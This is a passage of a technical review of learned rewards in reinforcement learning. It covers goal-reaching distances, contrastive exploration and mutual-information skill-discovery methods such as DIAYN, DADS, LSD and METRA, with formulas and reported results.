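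The network encodes the first and last images of a random clip. It starts from a random plan, predicts where that plan would lead, and repeatedly adjusts it to shrink the distance between the predicted outcome and the encoded last image. Training changes the encoder and the predictions until these plans match the actions the robot took. Because many action sequences can lead to the same image, the network learns a distribution over plans. After training, the researchers keep only the encoder and use the distance between two encoded images as a fixed reward.

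In one test, an agent had to arrange a simulated rope of seven beads into a given shape. For comparison, the researchers trained an inverse model, which predicts the actions that led from one image to another, and used distances in its embedding as the reward. That distance fell to almost zero once the gripper reached its position in the goal image, even with the rope untouched. This is probably because the actions can usually be inferred from the arm alone, so an inverse model can predict them while encoding little about the rope. The planning network's distance fell only when the rope took the right shape, and the agent brought the beads to within about 0.05 cm of their targets on average. On a real robot, after about a day of random movement, the planning network's reward led to a policy that pushed a stuffed toy to its goal. With the inverse model's reward, the robot got the toy to the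 middle of the table at best. The robot test had only three runs of the best policy for each reward.

Random movement seldom opens a cupboard or lifts a kettle, so a reward learned from it may never cover such states. In *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) used a separate policy to find new states. Their system, LEXA, learns a world model that predicts the results of actions. The explorer policy gets a reward for seeking states where several copies of the predictor disagree. The achiever policy practises reaching images from the agent's memory, mostly inside the world model's predictions.

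Mendonca and colleagues trained the achiever with one of two rewards. The first is the cosine similarity between the model's internal descriptions of the current state and the goal. The second is the negative of the temporal distance between them, which a network learns to estimate by predicting how many steps separate two images. Images from unrelated trajectories count as the maximum distance apart. The table gives the share of test goals each version reached.

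| Environment | Cosine similarity | Temporal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen with movable objects | 6.0% | 37.5% |
| Two blocks and two bins | 45.8% | 69.4% |
| Four-legged body, no objects | 56.1% | 31.4% |
| Two-legged walker, no objects | 73.1% | 36.7% |

Temporal distance works better than cosine similarity when the scene contains objects, but worse when it doesn't. Cosine similarity rewards matching the whole image, so when there are objects, the agent matches its own arm, which is easy, and neglects the rest. Temporal distance gives little weight to the arm, which can reach any position in a few steps, and more to objects that take longer to move. When the agent only has to match its own body, visual similarity is already a good guide, and learning a distance from scratch slows the agent down.

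The reward was only part of LEXA's advantage. An earlier method, Dynamic Distance Learning, also used temporal distance but explored less well. It reached none of the kitchen goals, though it slightly beat the temporal version of LEXA on the walker, with 40% success. Mendonca and colleagues also compared LEXA with DISCERN's published scores. DISCERN's original goals weren't available, so they generated new ones by the same procedure. LEXA reached 35.9% of the cartpole goals against DISCERN's 21.3%, and 40.9% of the finger goals against 21.8%. Both systems missed most of the goals in these two tasks.

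### Arriving quickly, reliably or for good

Both kinds of reward are still used. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) uses LEXA's temporal distance. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) trains a robot to navigate to the place shown in a picture. The reward is 1 when the average similarity between recent camera features and the picture's features reaches 0.8, and 0 otherwise.

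*ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) points out that temporal distance is flawed because the agent measures it only on attempts that reached the goal. If one action leads to the goal in five steps every time, and another does so once in ten tries and otherwise fails, both have a distance of five. The distance also doesn't reflect whether the agent stays at the goal or overshoots it.

Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) distinguish three meanings of "reaching" a goal in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*. The agent may earn a reward for every step it spends at the goal, for being there at one exact time, or for getting there at any point within a time limit. They prove that the best policies for these three rewards can differ, and illustrate this with an agent that can cross a river by a bridge or by a risky jump.

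Suppose the jump works 8% of the time and otherwise sweeps the agent away for good, while the bridge takes five steps. With a limit of three steps, the agent should jump, because it can't cross the bridge in time. If it instead earns a reward for every step at the goal and can stay there, it should take the bridge, which scores 0.9⁴ = 0.66 with γ = 0.9, against 0.08 for the jump. When nothing is random, the fastest route is often best under both objectives.

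DISCERN scores only the final state, so the reward depends on exact timing. Warde-Farley and colleagues gave the policy a clock as an input and found this helped with goal states the agent can reach but not hold, such as a pose it can only swing through.

ChronoSRL uses temporal distance to shape the agent's internal description of states, rather than as the reward. From that description, it predicts when the agent will arrive at the goal and how long it will stay nearby, and the policy maximises a combination of the two. On seven standard walking and navigation tasks, it typically matched the final performance of its strongest competitor with less than a third of the training. On a simulated four-legged robot, it was the only one of the four methods tested that learned to stay at a commanded position.

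### Distance to the goal as a fixed classifier

In *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021) showed that hand-written distances and learned classifiers belong to one family. Take DISCERN's bound and apply it to every state the agent visits instead of only the last. Then fix q as a Gaussian centred on the current state s, with spread σ. For a goal z,

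log q(z | s) = −‖z − s‖² / 2σ² + constant.

An agent that maximises the bound with this q minimises its squared distance to the goal, as ordinary goal-reaching agents do. Maximising such a bound is called variational empowerment, so ordinary goal-reaching is variational empowerment with a fixed classifier q. The bound is loose, but the reward does not change during training.

The smallest change to a fixed classifier is to learn a separate spread, σ, for each dimension of the state. Treating a dimension as unimportant means giving it a large σ, which lowers the reward through the −log σ in the formula's constant. Each σ therefore settles near the agent's typical error in that dimension. Choi and colleagues tested this on a point moving in two dimensions, with random gusts of wind along one of them. The learned spreads were 0.368 for the calm dimension and 1.648 for the windy one. They give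 the resulting reward as each error divided by its spread, so an error in the calm dimension counts about 4.5 times as much as an equal error in the windy one.

This shows how a learned reward can end up ignoring what the agent can't control. But it may also ignore what the agent could learn to control, because the spread grows wherever the agent misses its goals, whether the cause is wind or lack of practice. An agent that starts out bad at balancing poles would discount the pole, and then have less reason to improve.

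A more powerful classifier creates a different problem, because its reward can change abruptly over a small step. A neural network trained to recognise 20 skill codes from a point's position identified 91% of them correctly, but the boundaries between its regions were ragged because it had fitted the near-random movements of an untrained policy. Limiting how fast the network's output could change smoothed the boundaries and raised accuracy to 96%, but with 50 codes it lowered accuracy from 83% to 78%.

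Relabelling works for skills as well as goals. Choi and colleagues relabelled each episode with a code sampled from the classifier's prediction for its final state. With a simulated humanoid and 1,000 codes, this raised the classifier's accuracy from 10% to 76%. Goal learning and skill learning are exactly equivalent only when each goal is paired with one skill and each skill with one goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues drop that requirement, but get bounds instead of an equality.

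### Exploration without a separate reward

Contrastive reinforcement learning does without a separate reward model. It trains a critic that scores how likely the agent is to visit a future state s_f after taking action a in state s. The score is the dot product of two embeddings, φ(s, a) · ψ(s_f). In training, the critic has to pick out a state that did follow s and a from a set of states taken from elsewhere in the agent's memory. This resembles DISCERN's choice between goal and decoys, except that the right answer is always a state the agent went on to reach. An ideal critic's score is

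φ(s, a) · ψ(s_f) = log [ p(s_f | s, a) / p(s_f) ],

and the policy picks actions with a high score for the goal.

Like mutual information, this score is unaffected by the randomly flickering lamp in the five-cell corridor, because the lamp's probability is the same in the numerator and denominator and so cancels.

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) changed this method in one way, by having the agent always pursue the same difficult goal while collecting data. Its policy still trained on many goals from memory. In three tasks, a simulated arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block between bins or insert a peg. In a fourth, the agent had to cross a spiral maze. Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each arm task. The single-goal agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and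 11,724 in the maze.

Long before the agent first reached the chosen state, it had learned to move its hand, then to nudge the object, then to pick it up. It outperformed agents that practised on easy and hard goals chosen by people, and a standard algorithm trained on hand-written rewards for partial progress. When Liu and colleagues replaced the dot product with a single network that took state, action and goal together, the method stopped working well. They couldn't explain why the agent explored.

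Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. They assume that training brings φ(s, a) into line with the average of ψ over the states that follow. The score for a goal g then becomes

φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ E[ ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g) ].

Apart from the factor 1 − γ, this is an ordinary discounted return. The reward is the similarity ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g) between each visited state and the goal, and the agent learns this reward function without anyone designing it.

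At the start of training, all the embeddings are nearly identical, so every state has an embedding similar to the goal's. As the agent visits states, training removes the component they share, because it doesn't help tell futures apart. Suppose each embedding has length 1 and a component of 0.9 along the goal's direction. Even if the rest of two embeddings point in opposite directions, their dot product is 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. Without the shared component, two opposite embeddings of length 1 would have a dot product of −1. As visited states lose this component, they become less similar to the goal, and the agent moves on to states that still resemble it. Once the agent finds the goal, the states along the successful path become more similar to the goal, and the agent repeats the path.

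Bastankhah and colleagues tested this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of stacked disks, with a table of vectors instead of neural networks. The states the agent visited most had low similarity to the goal before it first succeeded and high similarity afterwards. When they replaced the vectors with a table holding one similarity score for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples.

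They also changed the similarities directly. When they gave a patch of a four-room maze the same embedding as the goal, the agent detoured through the patch even on successful trips. When they gave one room the opposite embedding, the agent avoided it. This is strong evidence that similarity drives the behaviour. The explanation for why similarity falls is less certain, because the proof keeps the goal's embedding fixed and gives all embeddings a fixed length, and Liu and colleagues' original method did neither. The rise in similarity along a successful path has been observed in experiments but not proved.

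If the critic already supplies a working reward, a separately learned one is less necessary, but it could still be used to detect when the agent has reached the goal. The critic's similarity is unreliable for this early on, because the states it rates as most similar to the goal may be ones the agent hasn't visited. A separate reward could also encode preferences about how the agent gets there, but Bohlinger and Peters do this within the critic by counting an undesirable step, such as a jerky movement, as more than one step.

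The critic doesn't determine the goal, though, and the choice of goal affects how the agent explores. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent an unreachable goal in a maze, it headed towards the goal, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored. In the table-based version of the four-room maze, Bastankhah and colleagues used a random vector as the goal, and the agent worked its way through the rooms.

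## Learning rewards for a set of distinguishable skills

DISCERN's agent pursued images of states it had already seen. When the agent instead draws an arbitrary label, the reward has to determine what behavior the label stands for. Most methods reward the agent when a skill classifier can predict the label from the states the agent visits.

### One classifier, one reward per skill

The mutual information between the skill Z and the state S, averaged over skills and the states they visit, is

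I(Z ; S) = E[ log p(z | s) − log p(z) ].

The agent knows p(z), the probability of drawing each skill. It doesn't know p(z | s), which depends on how often every skill visits state s, so it trains a classifier q(z | s) to estimate it. As with DISCERN, the estimate can only lower the total:

I(Z ; S) ≥ E[ log q(z | s) − log p(z) ].

The expression in brackets depends only on the skill and the current state, so it can serve as a reward:

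r(s, z) = log q(z | s) − log p(z).

Most papers on skill discovery use natural logarithms, so information is measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). With four equally likely skills, −log p(z) is log 4 = 1.39 nats, and the reward is as follows.

| Probability the classifier gives the correct skill | Reward in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.92 |
| 0.25 (pure guessing) | 0 |
| 0.70 | 1.03 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 |
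| 1.00 | 1.39 |

The reward reaches its maximum of 1.39 when the classifier is certain of the skill. Travelling further then earns the agent no more reward, which is one reason these methods often cover little of the reachable space.

One classifier supplies all four reward functions. Its probabilities sum to 1, so a state that pays well for one skill pays badly for the others. Suppose skill 1 accounts for 70% of past visits to the top-left corner of the nine-square room, and the other skills for 10% each. Skill 1 now earns 1.03 nats in that corner and the others lose 0.92. Skill 1 therefore goes there more often, the others stay away, and the classifier becomes more certain. Training alternates between the two networks:

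```
initialise the policy π(a | s, z) and the classifier q(z | s)
repeat:
    draw a skill z from p(z)
    run π for one episode with z fixed, and store the states
    for each stored state s:
        r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)
    update π by reinforcement learning to increase the total r
    update q to increase log q(z | s) on the stored states
```

Both updates raise the same lower bound on the mutual information, and the two are equal when q matches the true p(z | s). *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) assumes this match for its analysis. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) applies the method with several classifiers, each given its own part of the robot's observations. *UpSkill* (2026) adapts it to make language models give more varied answers.

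### Final states and a learned choice of skills

In Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), Gregor and colleagues gave this reward only for the final state of an episode. Their agent could also learn p(z) by sampling skills more often if they had earned high rewards.

Suppose skill 1 ends in one corner while skills 2 and 3 both end in another, so there are only two outcomes. If the agent draws all three skills equally often, the mutual information is 0.64 nats. If it draws skill 1 half the time, this rises to 0.69 nats, the maximum for two outcomes.

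In a grid where a random push followed 20% of moves, an agent learned 30 equally likely skills that ended in different small areas. Gregor and colleagues got this result with a linear model, but training failed when they switched to neural networks. They blamed a noisy reward that kept changing, and fixed the problem by holding the reward fixed while the policy learned, and the policy fixed while the reward learned. They also noticed that the reward discourages exploration. When the agent enters a new state, the classifier hasn't learned to associate it with any skill, so it probably predicts the wrong one and the agent gets little reward for going there.

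Their second algorithm replaced the separate codes with the agent's own actions. One network chooses the actions, and another infers each action from the history and the final observation. The second network is easier to train, because even a random walk provides correct examples of which actions led where. In a 25-by-25 grid of four rooms with no random pushes, the agent reached 6.0 nats with 25-step trajectories, equivalent to about 403 distinct states. In a six-by-six grid with three movable blocks, it reached 7.1 nats, or about 1,200 states. It learned to move around first and to push the blocks later.

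### A reward at every state

The best-known method of this kind is DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, built by changing VIC's recipe. DIAYN rewards the agent at every state, keeps p(z) uniform and adds a bonus for acting randomly. Its objective is

H(Z) − H(Z | S) + α H(A | S, Z),

where the last term is the entropy of the actions within each skill, and α = 0.1.

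Rewarding the agent in every state gives the policy more feedback and still lets skills share part of their route. In one test, the agent started in a narrow hallway that led to a room. The skills overlapped in the hallway and separated in the room, because the later rewards made up for the lack of reward in the hallway.

With a uniform p(z), the term −log p(z) is a constant, but Eysenbach and colleagues kept it because every reward would otherwise be zero or negative. Without the term, the agent would do best to end the episode quickly, for example by falling over.

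"Diversity Is All You Need" fixes p(z) because learning it leaves weaker skills with too little training. Suppose there are two skills, and the classifier typically gives the first a probability of 0.9 when it is running and the second 0.3 when it is running. The paper's update for a learned p(z) would then draw the first skill 75% of the time. The second would get less training, fall further behind and be drawn even less often. In an experiment with 50 skills, letting p(z) change reduced the effective number of skills, exp(H(Z)), about tenfold. VIC's learned distribution makes sense for skills that have finished training, but it is a poor way to decide which skills to train.

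The random-action bonus pushes skills apart, because a skill that moves randomly near another skill's states will sometimes enter them, and the classifier will then misidentify it. On a square grid, two skills that each wander over half of the squares score close to the best possible, and closer still as the grid grows. Without the bonus, two skills that each stand still on their own square would score as well as two that split the grid.

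The main experiments used simulated bodies. A two-legged "half-cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. A one-legged hopper learned some skills that kept it standing or hopping for a whole episode. These skills scored at least 1,000 on the standard task reward, which the agent had never received. Algorithms trained directly on that reward typically score 1,000 to 3,000. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk in curves but not in a straight line. None of its skills scored above 1,000, which is about the score an ant gets for doing nothing.

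### Skills with predictable results

A classifier can recognise a skill even if its results vary a lot from one run to the next. This is a problem for an agent that wants to chain skills together. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, therefore used the mutual information between the skill and the next state S′, given the current state:

I(S′ ; Z | S) = H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, Z).

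The first term asks for varied next states across skills, and the second for predictable ones within each skill. Instead of a classifier, their method, DADS, learns a model q(s′ | s, z) that predicts the next state. The reward is

r = log [ q(s′ | s, z) / ( (1/L) Σᵢ q(s′ | s, zᵢ) ) ],

where the sum runs over L skills drawn at random. Suppose the model gives the observed next state a probability of 0.7 under the current skill and 0.1 under each of three others. If the random draw contains each of the four skills once, the average is 0.25, and the reward is log(0.7 / 0.25) = 1.03 nats. This is the same as the reward from a classifier that gives the correct skill a probability of 0.7, because mutual information is symmetric.

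DADS learned different skills from DIAYN, though. With DADS, the half-cheetah ran forward and backward but avoided flips, because the landings were hard to predict. Repeated runs of the same ant skill also ended much closer together than with DIAYN.

The agent can also use the model to plan. Given a target position, it simulates sequences of skills, runs the first skill of the best sequence, and then plans again. Without further training, an ant that planned this way got closer to its targets than ants controlled by standard algorithms that learn a model of individual actions, including one trained on the test target itself. However, Sharma and colleagues had limited the model's predictions to the ant's horizontal coordinates, which built in the assumption that position mattered more than, say, the angles of its legs. They gave DIAYN the same help, but a controller trained to choose among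 DIAYN's skills still couldn't steer the ant to its targets.

### Coupling the agent to an object

A robot arm can make its skills distinguishable to a classifier by holding its gripper in a different place for each skill, without touching anything. *Mutual Information-based State-Control for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2020) drops the skill code. A designer splits the state into a part the agent controls directly, S_c, such as the gripper's position, and a part of interest, S_g, such as an object's position. The reward is an estimate of the mutual information between the two parts, I(S_g ; S_c). If the object never moves during an episode, S_g has zero entropy and the mutual information is zero, however much the arm moves.

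To estimate it, a network T scores pairs of object and gripper states. Real pairs come from the same moment, and shuffled pairs combine different moments of the same episode. The network maximises

E_real[ T ] − log E_shuffled[ exp(T) ],

which is a lower bound on the mutual information. In practice, the method calculates the reward from two neighbouring time steps, which is much cheaper than processing the whole episode for each one.

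With this reward alone, a simulated arm learned to push, slide and pick up objects. An arm trained with DIAYN mostly pushed or flicked them, even though Zhao and colleagues had based DIAYN's classifier on the object's position. The coupling reward has no codes, so it doesn't produce a set of skills by itself. When they trained the arm first with the coupling reward and then with DIAYN, it picked up the object and carried it to different places for different codes. Adding the coupling reward to DISCERN and the task reward raised the success rate at pick-and-place from 4.28% to 48.91%. *Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control* (2021) presents a later version of the method and describes it as the first to let an agent solve pick-and-place without any task reward.

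However, the measure detects correlation, which does not imply control. An arm that followed a ball rolling on its own would also earn a high reward. The designer can avoid this by choosing objects that move only when pushed.

### When all the skills start out the same

At the start of training, the agent tends to wander around the starting state whichever skill it follows. The classifier can do little better than guess which skill is being used, so all skills earn about the same reward everywhere. The policy and the classifier then hardly change. With four skills, chance differences may be enough for the classifier to start telling them apart. Levy, Rammohan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Hierarchical Empowerment* that this circularity is a main reason the methods learn so few skills when the range of skills is continuous.

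They replaced the learned classifier with the fixed Gaussian that Choi and colleagues had used to connect goal-reaching with empowerment. Each skill z is a displacement from the starting state s₀, and the agent's reward for its last action is the log-probability of the target s₀ + z under a Gaussian centred on the final state. Even if all skills currently end in the same place, each gets a higher reward for ending closer to its own target.

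A fixed classifier needs a sensible range of targets, and this method learns that range too. For each starting state, a second policy sets the centre and width of a box from which the agent draws its targets. The box policy maximises

H(Z | s₀) + E[ log-probability of the target ],

so a larger box earns more entropy, but targets the agent misses count against it. Take an agent on a line that can reach any point up to 1 unit away, and a Gaussian with a spread of 0.1. If the agent always gets as close as it can to its target, the best box extends 1.14 units each way. If the agent learns to go further, the box grows with it.

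Long skills remain hard to learn, so Levy and colleagues stacked several such policies. The lowest level chooses ordinary actions, and each level above chooses targets from the box of the level below. If every level makes ten decisions, three levels cover 1,000 actions. In the largest ant environment, a four-level agent learned to reach targets across an area of 800 by 800 units, with the longest trips taking over 13 minutes of simulated time. Levy and colleagues compare this with 30 by 30 for DADS and 4 by 4 for DIAYN, but those figures come from the earlier papers' experiments, which used different training set-ups. In a direct comparison on two smaller tasks, the new method solved both and a modified DIAYN solved neither.

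The method needs a simulator, and the reachable states must form a region that a box can cover. This holds for positions on an open floor but not for camera images.

### A classifier for each candidate policy

Later work by the same group located the problem more precisely. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of the three-cell corridor and has two skills that both end in the left cell. The classifier gives each skill a probability of 0.5 there. Suppose it also does so for the right cell, which it was never trained on. If skill 2 went right instead, the final state would identify the skill, and the mutual information would be 0.69 nats. But the old classifier would still give both skills a reward of zero, so the agent would gain no reward from the change.

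The classifier in this example is perfect for the current policy, and the bound is loose only for the policy the agent should switch to. *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2025) avoids the loose bound by fitting a separate classifier to each candidate policy. In the corridor, the new classifier would quickly learn that skill 2 goes right, and the candidate would score close to 0.69.

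Their algorithm treats all of the policy's parameters, θ, as a single action, whose reward is the bound for that policy. It trains a separate classifier and value estimate for each parameter, because there can be thousands of parameters and a network that took them all as input would be unwieldy. Each pair predicts how the bound changes when only its parameter changes. An outer network then adjusts θ in the direction that raises the bound.

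The agent also learns to represent its observations by maximising the same quantity. If its encoder gave opposite corners of a room the same description, the agent would have to use the same skills in both, and many of them would send it into a wall. Telling the corners apart allows more distinct skills. Levy and colleagues prove that no encoder gives higher average empowerment than one that keeps everything relevant to predicting the next observation.

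The table shows results in nats for three of the paper's six environments. "Old bound" is the paper's method without the policy-specific classifiers. CSF (contrastive successor features) is a newer skill-discovery method with a modified mutual-information objective.

| Environment | 2025 method | Old bound | VIC | DIAYN | CSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room, coordinates | 8.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
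| Room, noisy images | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Pushing an object, images | 6.4 | 2.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

In the first room, 8.0 nats corresponds to about 2,980 distinct skills, and 4.1 nats to about 60. The comparison with the old bound is the most informative, because little else differs between the two versions. The other scores may be too low. True mutual information is never negative, so a negative score means the bound is loose, and those skills could be more distinct than the score indicates.

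These environments are also simple, and the skills are only seven actions long. The method needs heavy computation and a model of how the environment responds to actions. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) had already relaxed the second requirement by using a model that predicts only a compressed description of the state at the end of a skill. In a four-room environment where the agent jumped to a random room after each action and could carry an object, this method learned 8.6 nats of skills, compared with 8.7 for a version with a perfect simulator. However, it used fixed action sequences, which limits it to short skills.

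### Which kind of empowerment these methods maximise

Papers often describe skill discovery as empowerment maximisation, which is true in a limited sense. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues point out that these methods raise effective empowerment, usually from a fixed starting state. VIC matches empowerment most closely because it uses the final state given the starting state. DIAYN uses all visited states and DADS uses single transitions, so their objectives are only related to empowerment.

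In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues make the link exact for a classifier that also sees the starting state. The value of a skill z is its expected discounted reward,

V(s₀, z) = (1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( log q(z | s₀, sₜ₊₁) − log p(z) ) ],

and averaging over skills gives

E_z[ V(s₀, z) ] ≤ E_eff(π, s₀) ≤ E_pot(s₀).

A better classifier narrows the first gap, and better skills narrow the second.

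Suppose an agent always starts in the left cell of the three-cell corridor. Perfect skills would raise its effective empowerment to that cell's potential empowerment. The middle cell has higher potential empowerment, but the skill reward gives the agent no reason to move there before starting a skill. The agent may pass through the middle cell on its way to the right cell, but it earns a reward there only if the middle cell helps identify the skill.

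The later methods of Levy and colleagues search for the best skills from many starting states, so they estimate potential empowerment across the environment. They still don't send the agent to the states with the highest values. That takes a separate policy, which maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ E_pot(sₜ) ].

In the corridor, this policy would walk to the middle cell and stay there.

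## Getting skills to cover more of the reachable states

A classifier's reward stops growing once the classifier can recognise every skill, so the skills often have low coverage, meaning they visit only a small share of the states the agent could reach.

### Why familiar states pay more

Gregor and colleagues noticed that this reward discourages exploration. Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) calculated the size of the effect in *Explore, Discover and Learn*. With N equally likely skills and a perfect classifier, a skill receives the maximum reward, log N, in a state that only it visits. In a state that no skill has visited, the reward is zero if the classifier gives every skill the same probability. With ten skills, the agent receives 2.30 nats for returning to a state that only its current skill visits and nothing for entering a new one. Rewards based on predicting states from skills,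 like the one in DADS, have the same flaw. Every skill gives an unseen state a probability near zero, so reaching that state does not distinguish one skill from another.

Campos and colleagues then trained agents in two-dimensional mazes. The agent saw its own coordinates but not the walls, and learned ten skills, each lasting 50 steps. In a maze of rooms joined by narrow gaps, most of the skills learned by a classifier-based method and a version of DADS stayed in the first room. Training didn't expand the set of visited states beyond those that a policy with random weights reached.

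The trained classifier didn't quite match the theory, though. In parts of the maze the agent had never seen, it extended the boundaries between skills instead of giving every skill the same probability, so a new state could yield as much reward as a familiar one. The agent still stayed near the start, because each skill received its full reward as soon as it entered its own region. In this maze, having nothing to gain from going further seems to have mattered more than a penalty for novelty.

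Their remedy, EDL, splits the problem into three stages.

1. **Exploration.** Collect states spread evenly over everything the agent can reach, either with a separate exploration policy or from an oracle that knows the maze.
2. **Skill discovery.** Train an autoencoder to compress these states into ten codes. Each code comes to represent one region, and the decoder gives a distribution q(s | z) over the states in it.
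3. **Skill learning.** Train a policy with the fixed reward log q(s | z), which rises as the agent approaches the centre of its region.

EDL still maximises the mutual information between skills and states, but the agent's current policy no longer determines which states are included. In a simple maze, EDL's skills covered the whole area, while the older methods never reached the right-hand side. In a corridor, EDL learned similar skills whether the agent started in the centre or on the left, while the older methods learned completely different skills from each starting point.

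In the harder maze of connected rooms, the exploration policy failed, so Campos and colleagues used the oracle. The reward also ignored walls, so an agent could get stuck at a point close to its target in a straight line but far from it by any open route. Campos and colleagues needed an additional technique to get agents unstuck. EDL shows that good coverage is compatible with mutual information, but only if the states have already been explored by some other means.

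### Rewards that grow with distance

Seohong Park led three papers that instead changed the objective. The first, *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022), starts from the fact that tiny differences between states are enough to maximise mutual information. When Park and colleagues trained a simulated ant with DIAYN and continuous skill codes, it learned to hold various postures in place, because its joint angles were enough to identify the code. Sharma and colleagues had avoided this by limiting DADS to the ant's horizontal position.

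Their method, LSD, comes from a small change to Variational Intrinsic Control. Let φ be a network that turns a state into a short vector, and let Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) be the change in that vector over an episode. If the classifier is a Gaussian centred on Δ, its reward is

log q(z | s₀, s_T) = −½‖z − Δ‖² + constant = Δ · z − ½‖Δ‖² + constant′.

(The last step treats the length of z as fixed.) The first term rises as the agent moves further in the direction of z, and the second penalises distance. Their sum peaks at Δ = z, so going further reduces the reward. LSD drops the second term. But then the network could raise the reward without any movement, just by multiplying its outputs by a thousand. LSD prevents this by requiring that

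‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

A large change in φ now requires a large change in the state. LSD's ant and humanoid covered more ground than those trained with any of the methods it was compared with, including versions of DIAYN and DADS that distinguished skills only by horizontal position. With 16 separate codes, the ant learned five ways of walking, six of turning, three poses and two flips.

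LSD measures distance as a straight line between state vectors, so moving a gripper by 10 cm counts as much as moving an object by 10 cm. A simulated arm trained this way waved its gripper around and ignored the object. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the straight-line distance with a learned one. Its method, CSD, trains a model q(s′ | s) of where the agent's current skills usually lead, and uses a distance based on −log q(s′ | s), so less likely transitions count as longer. As gripper movements become routine, their reward falls, and the arm gets more reward for pushing the object, which is still rare.

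The learned quantity doesn't have to obey the usual rules for distances, such as being the same in both directions, because the limit on φ enforces them automatically. With CSD, the arm pushed the object in many directions, although the method had no information about which part of the state described the object. CSD could still perform poorly with camera images, because its model has to predict the full next state.

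### METRA

The third paper, *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023), uses temporal distance, as does one version of LEXA. *METRA* defines temporal distance as the smallest number of steps from one state to another. This distance doesn't depend on whether the agent observes coordinates or pixels.

Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of states and skills, p(s, z), and the distribution they would have if they were independent, p(s)p(z). This divergence does not depend on how far apart the states are. METRA starts instead from the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

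This is hard to compute directly, but it can be rewritten as a search for a scoring function f(s, z) that is high for real pairs of states and skills and low for shuffled ones, and that can't change faster than distance allows. Park and colleagues look only at the final state and set f(s, z) = φ(s) · z. The codes average to zero, so the score of the shuffled pairs vanishes, and the objective becomes

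maximise E[ Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) · z ],

subject to ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for any two states one step apart.

The policy's reward for each step is therefore

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

Because φ changes by at most 1 per step, its values at two states differ by at most k if the quickest route between them takes k steps.

Suppose a four-legged robot has 50 steps and the code z = (1, 0). It can raise a leg fully in three steps, or walk in a straight line to a place that takes all 50 steps to reach. Without discounting, the intermediate values of φ cancel, and the total reward is (φ(s₅₀) − φ(s₀)) · z. The raised leg is three steps from the starting pose, so holding it up earns at most 3 over the whole episode, while the walk can earn 50. If the robot twitches the leg up and down, lowering the leg cancels the reward from raising it.

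A skill classifier would give the walk and the raised leg the same reward. Suppose there are four skills, and the classifier is at chance for the first three steps but certain of the skill for the remaining 47. The total reward is then 47 × 1.39 = 65 nats for either behavior.

The network φ trains on the same objective, which also favors representing position on the ground over leg height. A dimension that tracks position can contribute 50, while one that tracks leg height can contribute at most 3, and one that tracks the corridor's flickering lamp would contribute zero on average. With a two-dimensional φ, METRA learned to track horizontal position for an ant that observed its joints and for a humanoid that received only images.

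Training repeats four steps.

1. Draw a code z, run the policy for an episode and store the transitions.
2. Adjust φ to increase (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z on stored transitions, with a penalty of weight λ when φ moves by more than 1.
3. Raise λ if too many steps break the limit, and lower it otherwise.
4. Update the policy with the reward r.

The agent can also use the trained φ to reach a state g from s without further training, by choosing the code that points from φ(s) to φ(g).

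Park and colleagues tested METRA on an ant and a half-cheetah that observed their joints, and on a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a kitchen arm that saw 64-by-64-pixel images. METRA had the best coverage in most of these environments, and was the only method that learned from images to move in varied directions. The researchers had made this easier by colouring the floor so that an image would show the agent where it was. Methods that only explore did worse on the ant, apparently because there are endless new combinations of joint angles to try. METRA also beat LEXA on all five goal-reaching tasks.

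One weakness of METRA is that distances in φ are the same in both directions, while temporal distances may not be. If the agent can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 100 steps to climb back, φ can place the two states at most 1 apart, so METRA would barely distinguish them.

### Is METRA still maximising mutual information?

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argued in *Can a MISL Fly?* that skill discovery need not move beyond mutual information, although METRA's success had seemed to show otherwise. They first pointed out that METRA uses a single penalty weight λ for all transitions, and argued that METRA therefore limits the squared step length only on average. With an average limit of 1, nine steps of length 0 would leave room for one of length √10 ≈ 3.2, so φ could exaggerate a rare twitch. After training METRA on the ant, they found an average squared length of 0.9884, close to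 the predicted 1, with the values for individual steps spread around it.

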